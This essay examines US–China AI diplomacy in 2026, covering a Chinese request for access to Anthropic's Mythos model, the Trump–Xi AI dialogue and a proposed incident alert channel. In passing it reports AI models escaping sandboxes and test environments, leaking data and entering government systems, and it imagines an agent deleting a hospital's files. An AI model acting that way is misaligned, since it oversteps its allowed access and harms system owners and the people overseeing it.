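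Several participants and other Chinese experts wanted the government talks to resume. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for their revival, and at the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI, according to Concordia AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), who had spent much of the time since the last official talks taking part in unofficial ones, called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

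## An urgent request at an unofficial meeting, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any computer running it. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* adds that the model escaped a sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it, and leaked information onto the open internet.

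Anthropic gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This was meant to let them repair their systems before anyone else had a similar model. Many partners had already used the model for several weeks when it was announced, and Anthropic was discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. The US and Chinese governments were holding no talks on AI, so no American official had a routine occasion to tell Beijing about the model in advance.

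### A model that China could not use

Anthropic had barred Chinese customers well before it announced Mythos. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it operated (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms*, 2025). In the Mythos announcement, Anthropic described cyber defence as a priority for democratic states and said the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

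Few Chinese commentators doubted what Anthropic said about the model. A writer for Founder Park, a Chinese site for entrepreneurs, imagined the company selling protection against attacks and ranking its customers by their values as well as their payments. A cybersecurity researcher, speaking under a pseudonym, thought the published flaws would not empty anyone's Alipay account, but worried that people with almost no skill could soon mount attacks that used to take experts months. The head start for big companies therefore seemed sensible to the researcher. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, said in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

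Analysts in China for IDC, a market research firm, had a more practical complaint. Chinese banks, hospitals, power companies and government offices use much of the same open-source software in which Mythos was finding flaws. Anthropic's partners could find and fix those flaws quickly, while Chinese companies had to search for them on their own and would stay exposed for longer. The analysts overstated this a little, because once the maintainers of Linux publish a fix, anyone in China can install it. But Anthropic's programme offered nothing for the software that Chinese companies write themselves.

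So a Chinese expert could have had a good defensive reason to want access to Mythos. But a model that can find vulnerabilities in a Chinese bank's software can also find them in an American bank's, so someone planning an attack would have asked Anthropic for the same access.

### The exchange in Singapore

Later that April, the Carnegie Endowment hosted a closed-door track-two meeting in Singapore. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff there to give China access to Mythos, and they refused. News of the exchange alarmed officials at the National Security Council, the White House staff who advise the president on foreign policy and defence. The New York Times first reported the exchange on 11 May, two days before President Trump arrived in Beijing. Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* summarises the Times report.

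Whether the Chinese government was behind the request is much less certain. US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, but Telecom Live's summary gives no evidence for this, and the officials had an interest in presenting China as eager to get the model. No reporter asks about Singapore in the transcript of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 12, 2026* (2026), so the spokesperson had no occasion to confirm or deny anything.

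Telecom Live also leaves out who told the White House. Anthropic could have, since it was already talking to officials about Mythos. Another American at the meeting could have passed the story on, or an intelligence agency could have picked it up. If a participant reported it, an unofficial meeting had a working way to reach the president's staff, but participants in a future meeting couldn't count on an intelligence agency overhearing them.

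The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* adds that Anthropic refused immediately. That is plausible given the company's rules, but the article also says that only 40 institutions, all American or British, had access to the model. Anthropic's own count differs, so the article's other details deserve some caution.

Anthropic's later public comments concern Chinese access in general. In June a spokesperson said that the company prohibits use of its products from within China, and that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports this as part of a later dispute over the security of Anthropic's models. If the statement also covers April and May, the officials who were alarmed by an approach to Anthropic never discussed it with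 the company.

Singer argued in a Carnegie commentary on 13 May that the two countries should compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, with clear limits on what they share. For example, neither side should explain how it prompts a model to reveal sensitive data. The commentary does not mention the request, but access to Mythos would have gone far beyond those limits.

### Scholar or envoy?

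The Chinese representative made the request to a company, and the White House knew about it within five weeks. But the representative may not have meant the White House to find out, and the officials who heard about the request had to work out for themselves what it meant.

They could not tell on whose behalf the representative was speaking. A scholar who had read about Mythos might have seen a chance to ask, or a ministry might have encouraged or ordered the question. Even approval from Beijing could mean several things, because an official might have cleared a list of topics for the trip without ever thinking of a request for the model itself. If China's leaders had ordered the request, Washington had learned that they felt exposed, but if the scholar was acting alone, it had learned very little.

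People in Washington were inclined to believe the more suspicious explanations at the time. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models by distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers). According to the Los Angeles Times, the office did not say that Beijing had endorsed this. The officials who spoke to The New York Times about the Singapore case did connect it to Beijing.

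American planners had faced the same difficulty in 2022 with Hu Xijin's tweet about Pelosi's aircraft. Beijing itself has sometimes blurred the line between officials and scholars. Fu and Kok (2026) reported in *‘Where is China’ ask delegates at Asian defence forum* that China's defence minister stayed away from Asia's main defence forum, also held in Singapore, at the end of May 2026, and that China sent a low-profile delegation of military "experts and scholars" instead. An American official who knows that scholars can stand in for a minister will naturally wonder whether the scholars at another meeting also represent the government.

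Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in track-two talks, reports that some Chinese experts are similarly suspicious of Americans and see their proposals for joint safety evaluations as a possible way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies. Each side therefore has trouble telling an offer of cooperation from an attempt at spying when they discuss access to a model.

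The choice of Anthropic made the request look even stranger. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for technological sanctions on China, and some people there call the company's Claude models the "anti-China AI". One Anthropic policy paper uses the term "export controls" 16 times, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI*. Anthropic's rules already forbade what the representative wanted, and a well-informed Chinese expert would have expected the staff in Singapore to refuse. Officials who suspected a probe had some grounds for it, because either the representative had badly misjudged Anthropic or the request had another purpose, such as registering a complaint or seeing how the company would react.

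The Americans might have been less suspicious of a warning about a real emergency. The representative was asking for something valuable, which gave the Americans a reason to look for a hidden motive. Someone who says "one of our models has escaped and is attacking hospitals" is admitting something embarrassing and asking for nothing. But a warning could easily come with a request. If the same person then asked Anthropic to use Mythos to find the flaw that the runaway model was exploiting, the Americans would again have to decide whether they were helping a victim or strengthening a rival.

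### The case that the meeting did its job

The episode also has a more favourable interpretation. The two governments had no AI talks in which a Chinese official could say that Mythos frightened Beijing, but someone at a track-two meeting conveyed at least part of that message, and it reached the people who advise the president.

Later reporting supports part of this. In August, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (The Business Times, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that officials in Beijing saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons. They said the officials also questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, which is much the same complaint that the think-tank representative had made in April.

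It is less clear whether they already felt that way in April. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, had heard conflicting accounts by the time of the summit. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he said some people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy found it calm, as though Mythos were just another cyber problem. Others said officials seemed badly shaken and wanted to talk. The representative in Singapore could have been speaking for the shaken officials but not for the government as a whole.

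The request was also less outlandish than the alarm in Washington suggests. China Books Review's *Before parity* proposes that the United States offer something similar in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run Mythos, with a cap on usage, on the code of a few systemically important Chinese firms. The firms would learn about flaws in their code without controlling the model. The essay also assumes that China's intelligence services are doing everything they can to get at Mythos. That is consistent with the request, because a frightened government might ask for help and also try to steal the model.

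The White House's apparent conclusion weakens the favourable reading. According to Telecom Live's summary, officials were alarmed that China was trying to obtain the model, and nothing in the summary suggests that they understood Chinese fears any better afterwards. Concern about Chinese access persisted, and Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to the June restrictions that led Anthropic to take its newest models off the market. Fortune puts more weight on a warning from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. Neither outlet traces the restrictions to the Singapore meeting.

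The publicity may also have done some harm. An exchange at a closed-door meeting ended up in a newspaper, with American officials describing it as the work of Beijing. A Chinese scholar with something urgent to say at the next meeting would have to consider that risk. Contacts were already getting harder to arrange. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Laurie Chen of Reuters in May that it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI, but that a good summit might help.

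### The road to the Beijing summit

According to Geopolitechs, a US Treasury official told the media on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in Beijing, and that the two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors. It is difficult to credit the Singapore meeting with putting AI on the agenda, because Telecom Live dates that meeting only to April and it may have taken place after the Treasury had decided to include AI.

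On 6 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were considering regular official talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, and Beijing had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. When asked the next day, China's Foreign Ministry said it had no information. On 10 May a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to use the summit to start discussing a "channel of communication" on AI, but that its form and how formal it would be were not yet decided.

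Two US officials told Chen that substantive commitments on AI were unlikely. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) lists supplies of rare earths, a board of trade and Chinese purchases, but not AI, as the concrete results that Washington wanted.

Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed on 14–15 May that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. According to AI Safety in China, China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement and described a "constructive exchange" on AI. Bessent ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Wang (2026) also counts the agreement among the summit's few concrete results. But neither government said who would take part, and the Chinese announcement did not say what the talks would cover. Bessent expected the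 talks to start within four to eight weeks. By late July, the expected start had moved to September, and the two sides had still not settled the place, participants or agenda, according to Quartz (2026).

### What brought the governments back to the table

Mythos was probably the main reason. For more than a year, senior members of the Trump administration had mocked AI safety. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at the National Security Council under Biden, told ChinaTalk that this changed in the month after Anthropic began briefing officials on what the model could do. The Los Angeles Times reports that a meeting with the heads of America's biggest banks about the banks' vulnerabilities "spooked" Bessent, who then advised colleagues that the government should review new models before release. These conversations were all between Americans, so the administration could have reached the same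 view even if no Chinese scholar had gone to Singapore.

Mythos also gave Washington a reason to involve China. Amodei thought Chinese developers might be only six to twelve months behind it. If the United States restricted access to such models and China did not, criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese one. American companies would also resent a safety review that slowed them down but not their Chinese competitors. Geopolitechs gives both arguments, which fit the timing better than any theory about track two. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the administration's attitude had changed "in the past few weeks". He thought China's sense of urgency had risen too.

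Serving officials then arranged the talks. Before the summit, they quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. A source briefed on China's approach told Chen that Beijing had suggested a formal dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. Sheehan, who had no inside information, had the impression that the Americans were the ones pressing to discuss AI. Both could be right if Washington raised the subject and Beijing proposed the format. Bessent was an obvious choice because, as MeriTalk notes, he was organising the summit for the American side. But neither the Treasury nor China's finance ministry specialises in AI, so officials who took part would need technical help to judge a report of a runaway model.

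Unofficial contacts probably had more influence on the topics the talks could cover. Participants in track-two dialogues had called for official talks long before Mythos, and American experts had used those meetings to argue for incident reporting and early-warning systems. Two days before the summit, Xiao Qian published an appeal for narrow cooperation on clearly shared risks, including communication about AI incidents. Singer thought a useful conversation had become possible between 2024 and 2026 because China had also begun to take extreme risks seriously. As evidence, he cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an IDAIS partner, which now tested models for such risks and got results that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had found similar to his own company's.

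A direct influence on the decision to talk is harder to find. The scientists at the IDAIS meeting in London warned about cyberattacks by non-state actors less than a week before the Treasury official mentioned the same threat, but that is very little time for a statement to change government policy. Other people were saying similar things. On 21 April, *The global AI threat has arrived* (Zhang, 2026) drew attention to a co-written article calling for US–China diplomacy on the new cyber risks. Because so many people were alarmed by the same model, agreement between scientists and officials does not show that one group persuaded the other.

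The two governments also seem to have feared different adversaries. Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. Sheehan suggested, as a "half-baked take", that China worries less than America about foreign terrorists and much more about the United States. Gewirtz disagreed, pointing to the Communist Party's habit of planning for the worst from every direction. But the August report from Beijing fits Sheehan's view fairly well, because it described officials who feared that someone would use Mythos against China. If a similar model broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Washington might at first suspect a criminal gang, while officials in Beijing might suspect the US government.

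## The governments agree on an alert channel, May to December 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi promised talks on AI without settling their purpose. Researchers and former officials in the United States argued over the summer about what that purpose should be. IAPS wanted a line for urgent warnings. Some wanted only regular meetings of technical experts, and others thought the two governments should agree on limits for AI itself. In September the presidents agreed on a dialogue and an alert channel, which each government described in three sentences.

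### A line for AI incidents

Soon after the May summit, Elmgren and Koh of IAPS published a provisional design for a line. They saw four gaps in the existing links between the two capitals:

- Speed: an AI incident may need faster procedures than diplomatic cables and ordinary hotlines allow.
- Expertise: the people on those links are not equipped to describe what an AI system is doing or to judge how serious it is.
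- Protocols: the two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents.
- Resilience: Beijing has left calls unanswered during political quarrels.

They proposed a channel so limited that neither government would lose much by joining. Taking part would be voluntary, and officials would exchange only technical facts about incidents. Only the United States and China would belong, because they lead in frontier AI and more members would bring competing agendas. Civilian agencies would run the channel, since military links may be especially sensitive to political shocks. Officials would also use it for routine exchanges between emergencies to keep it working.

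Routine use would help with speed and expertise, because the people at both ends would know each other and have practised describing a model's behaviour. It would do less for resilience. Chinese staff answered test calls on the Defense Telephone Link, but Beijing still declined the call about the balloon.

Elmgren and Koh would reserve the channel for risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft and misuse by non-state actors. The governments would handle clearly hostile acts by the other state elsewhere, and would not use the channel to argue about blame. This should make the channel easier to agree on. But in the first hours of an emergency, officials might not know what kind of event they were facing. If an American model attacked Chinese power stations, Beijing would most urgently want to know whether Washington had ordered the attack. Washington could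 use the channel to report that a company had lost control of the model, but the two governments would have to discuss responsibility elsewhere.

Elmgren and Koh suggested the State Department for the American end, with technical support from CAISI. The department already hosts the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notifications with other governments. CAISI has testing agreements with the main American developers, so it could quickly find the engineers who built a failing model. An AI centre could copy the staffing of the nuclear one, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

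Elmgren and Koh suggested that the Foreign Ministry handle the Chinese end with the CAC. The ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical knowledge. The CAC oversees security assessments of AI models and is close to senior leaders. Elmgren and Koh also considered putting the CAC in charge. They thought it could pass a notification to technical staff without first sending it up the political hierarchy, which would help China understand a warning sooner. A reply might still have to wait for the leadership's approval, as replies from the Chinese military do.

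American officials might worry that China would demand concessions for joining, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the strongest protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened, because then neither has a reason to demand concessions for taking part. As signs of this, they cited Anthropic's Mythos, which had changed minds in Washington, and China's 2025 emergency plan, which listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

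They also conceded that neither country has a well-developed domestic system for reporting AI incidents. Neither government can warn the other about an accident that a company has kept secret. They still wanted work on the channel to begin at once, because it would take time to set up.

### Regular meetings behind the line

IAPS also proposed a standing dialogue to support the line. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren modeled it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They concluded from such arrangements that the two governments can keep talking about shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find the talks useful.

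In their dialogue, the two sides would develop shared definitions, exchange information about risks and domestic rules, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, from both military and civilian fields. The two sides would also adapt existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world.

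This design would fix some of what went wrong in Geneva, where the two delegations came with different agendas and no companies took part. The reviews would also take up how one country can investigate its own accident in a way the other will believe, a problem the experts in Thailand had struggled with.

However, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks, along with other military talks, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and the maritime talks did not resume until 2024. Elmgren and Koh thought notification could be either part of a standing dialogue or separate from it. A standing dialogue would give the people on an alert line regular practice with each other, but a separate line would be safer for an emergency, because a government that walked out of the dialogue might also abandon a line that was part of it.

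### How much to ask of Beijing

MacCarthy and Schonander proposed a more modest plan, in which technical experts from the two governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander credit this parallel approach to Matt Sheehan of Carnegie and cite the 2024 nuclear statement as a possible model.

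MacCarthy and Schonander argued against two more ambitious ideas, saying that red lines and limits on releasing models should wait until the two sides had built some trust. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would constrain China's development of AI somewhat and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on subjects such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft.

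Their objection is stronger against McGuire than against Triolo. If the two countries limited what they could build, each would want to check that the other was complying, and neither has agreed to that kind of inspection. But a red line can also just trigger a phone call. The governments could promise to warn each other promptly when a model copied itself without approval, and still keep developing models. They would need to agree on what counted as copying and how soon the warning was due, which is much less than an arms control treaty would require.

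Even MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that each side might commit to contacting the other between meetings if something urgent happened. This comes close to an alert line, but it has no designated office or procedure. An expert in Beijing who received an urgent message from an American acquaintance would still need to know whether they were allowed to answer.

Other experts doubt that a new line would help much. Morris and Marcrum warned in 2022 that another hotline was not the answer, and Kimmel suspects that China might ignore an AI hotline in a sensitive incident, as it ignored the call about the balloon. Kimmel also recalls that the two governments promised in 2015 not to knowingly support commercial cyber-theft. The promise was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. An AI alert would raise the same difficulty whenever the sender claimed that the harm was accidental.

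### A poll of thirteen people

Kimmel polled seven former officials who had taken part in US–China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from track-two or AI safety work. They rated each of twelve topics from 1 to 5 for both feasibility (the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress) and value in reducing serious risks.

The former officials rated two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already reached their understanding in Lima, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. Kimmel thought a statement of principles might help with the software work but noted that the work would require close cooperation. It would also address one of the Chinese analysts' complaints about Mythos.

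The track-two group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent. Four areas ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: help from AI models with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Kimmel thinks the two governments' interests generally align on all of these except nuclear risk.

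The gap has two plausible explanations. Former officials have watched talks collapse for reasons unrelated to their subject, so they may know something that the track-two participants don't. But they mostly negotiated on other subjects and before Mythos, so they may also be slow to notice that both governments have become more worried about AI. The poll cannot distinguish between them.

The poll included too few people to measure the gap reliably. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average for that topic would have risen by almost 0.3 points. A diplomat with other contacts might also have assembled a more hopeful group. No serving official took part, and the former officials were all American, so the poll gives little idea of what Beijing would consider feasible. At most, it suggests that people planning for an emergency should ask former negotiators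 what could go wrong before relying on track-two participants' optimism.

### Expertise in one office, authority in another

Even if both presidents wanted a channel to work, their governments might struggle to run one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are usually not the people with power.

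In Washington, CAISI knows the most about testing frontier models, but it works with companies by voluntary agreement and cannot stop a release. Its position has also been unsteady. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to pause publishing its model evaluations. The expertise on nuclear risks is in the Energy Department, whose laboratories have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since 2024. Bessent, who led the talks with China, has only a small staff to coordinate these agencies.

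China's ministries have a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry can represent China abroad but lacks the rank and budget to direct the agencies that manage AI. The CAC has more authority. Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff, holds posts that put him above the CAC. The Asia Society expects the CAC's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. This is a good argument for Elmgren and Koh's alternative of putting the CAC in charge of the Chinese end.

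The argument about bureaucracy is persuasive for long negotiations on testing and release rules, which need several agencies to agree, but a first alert requires less coordination. A duty officer who cannot evaluate a model can still report that one has escaped, if the officer knows which engineer and which senior official to call. The officer's lack of expertise would cause more trouble an hour later, when Beijing asked what the model could do and whether Washington had shut down every copy.

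### Three sentences from each government

The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer ended up discussing AI at trade talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report on trade with only one sentence on AI, at the end. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had concentrated on creating the channel.

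Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the American wording, and China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) has the Chinese text in English.

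| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The alert channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

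The two texts match almost word for word, unlike the accounts of the Geneva talks. Both governments publicly accept that the channel should exist. Both also refer to a "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted the New York conversation as the first.

The most visible difference is the name of the technology. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only a matter of taste, though an engineer might take "SI incidents" to cover only the most advanced models, and "AI incidents" to include a fault in a simple program that balances a power grid. If the people who run the channel have not agreed on which incidents it covers, they could lose time deciding whether to report a fault through it.

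The texts leave out most of what an emergency would require. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the governments would tell each other. Neither text sets a deadline for answering. Even the Defense Telephone Link has written rules on notice and replies, although they have not guaranteed an answer.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". An accident with an AI-enabled weapon, like the one in the Green-Land exercise, might be handled under the military arrangement instead of through the alert channel. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on crisis management and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the friendship between two leaders. ABC News' *China and the US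 agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which quotes Wang, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

### November in Shenzhen

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Mao may have been avoiding the question, but the answer also suggests that the Foreign Ministry, which Elmgren and Koh had proposed as a host, was not leading the dialogue.

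Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

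China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event. Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that Bessent hoped to build the channel with China, which suggests that the channel was still a plan. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still left out who would staff the channel, what either side had to report and what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack.

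Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military actions on its own. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how it would work.

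It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. The governments had announced no separate date by 17 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers Bessent's remarks about Shenzhen at length but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the alert channel. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. If so, nothing suggests that the people who would send and receive alerts met each other there.

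In the same interview, Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Such attacks would be an obvious subject for an alert, because Chinese developers could help identify the model and explain how it behaves. But Bessent discussed them on television as a reason to outcompete China, which made Beijing more likely to treat an alert about a Chinese model as an accusation. The Commerce Department had also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips earlier that week.

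By early December, both presidents had endorsed the channel, giving it the authority that unofficial contacts lack. It was still unknown who would answer an alert, or how quickly. The channel could be further along than the public record suggests, since the governments would have good reasons to keep telephone numbers and technical thresholds secret. But they have no obvious reason to hide the name of the responsible agency, which a company or laboratory with a warning would need to know.

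### Incidents before and after the agreement

Some early tests came in 2026. Before the September summit, Kimmel wrote that AI security incidents were becoming more frequent, and mentioned AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. In June, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

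The two governments did not agree to establish the alert channel until late September, so nobody could have used it for these incidents. Neither Kimmel nor EconoTimes mentions a warning to Beijing through any other line, official or unofficial, though one may have gone unreported. There would have been little reason to warn Beijing about the Australian case, which involved an American company and an Australian government service.

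The Australian case would probably also not meet Elmgren and Koh's definition of an AI incident, since it posed no urgent danger to life or property. It would suit the routine exchanges they recommend. If the same model later entered a Chinese government service, Beijing might well suspect American spies. Officials who had already discussed the Australian case would know that a model could do this during a test, and might be more willing to believe it was an accident.

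A harder test came on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed the discovery.

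It is unclear whether Washington also told Beijing, through the alert channel or otherwise. Under Elmgren and Koh's definition it may not have needed to, because no AI system had malfunctioned, nobody had misused one, and the danger was not yet urgent. But a break in widely used cryptography could harm Chinese banks and ministries more than many accidents that fit the definition.

Washington would also have had a reason to stay silent. An intelligence agency that knows of a weakness can exploit it, and telling a rival would let the rival exploit it too. Unlike a theft of model weights, which threatens both governments, a secret mathematical discovery gives an advantage to whoever has it, so neither government can assume the other would use the alert channel to share one.

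Unofficial ties would not easily get around this. The companies had restricted access to the findings, so an OpenAI researcher who described them to a friend at Tsinghua would break the company's rules and perhaps the law. The researcher could still repeat the public advice. The companies had said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so the friend could urge Chinese institutions to move to quantum-resistant cryptography sooner. This would help over the following months, but it would not reveal which systems were most exposed.

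### What the line leaves to unofficial ties

The alert channel will connect two governments, but the first people to notice an AI incident will often work for a company or a laboratory. If they hesitate to report it, or if their report is held up in a ministry, no alert will go out over the channel. A Chinese engineer who confided in an American colleague could give Washington a reason to call Beijing and ask, but would be taking a serious personal risk.

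Officials will also need help to understand what they hear. The Asia Society found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not seriously engaged with China's AI safety community. It described the scientists in that community, including Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, as the most likely source of the technical expertise and trust that a government channel will need. Their Western colleagues in IDAIS already know them and could tell CAISI before an emergency which Chinese specialists understand which kinds of failure.

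Unofficial groups have already begun working out much of the missing detail. The channel's staff could start from the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries and Qi Haotian's template for a first report. Kimmel suggests that the two governments ask outside experts for ideas through a public comment process, as Washington did for its new trade board with China, and that they build closer ties to the track-two meetings.

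Elmgren and Koh's rules would exclude clearly hostile acts by a state from the official line, and incidents that are worrying but not urgent might never reach it. Scientists can discuss both at their own meetings, although a Chinese scholar may not be free to talk about an attack that Beijing has blamed on the United States. Scientists could also help if an official alert went unanswered. For example, an American scientist could tell a colleague at Tsinghua that Washington had sent an alert, and the colleague could call a contact in a ministry to ask whether anyone had read it.

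## Whether a warning could travel through unofficial ties

Suppose that one winter morning in San Francisco, engineers at an American AI company find that an AI agent has gotten onto servers in China and is deleting files there, including a hospital's. They had told it to clean up a customer's computer network. The engineers cut the agent off from the model that runs it, but programs it installed are still running on the Chinese servers. One of the engineers, Dana, has met Wen, a computer scientist at a state university in Beijing, at three unofficial meetings on AI safety and has his private number.

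The case is hypothetical and both people are fictional. Dana's company would presumably also tell US officials, who might use the official alert channel if it is working by then. A call to Wen would work only if Dana has permission to speak, Wen picks up and believes her, he gets the news to someone who can act, and she receives a reply she can trust.

### Permission to speak

Employment contracts usually forbid staff to discuss an undisclosed incident with outsiders, so Dana would need approval from the company's lawyers and security team. They might worry about lawsuits and what else she might say. Calling China during an accident is a much bigger step than attending a track-two meeting, and Guest and Williams note that developers may be wary of allowing even that, in case staff reveal what the company has achieved internally.

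The lawyers would also consider export controls, because US export law covers information as well as goods. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the regulation in force in August 2026, covers certain tools and know-how for breaking into computers. It lets Americans send many of these abroad without a licence, but generally not to government bodies in China. Those bodies include government-operated research institutions, and Wen's university might be one.

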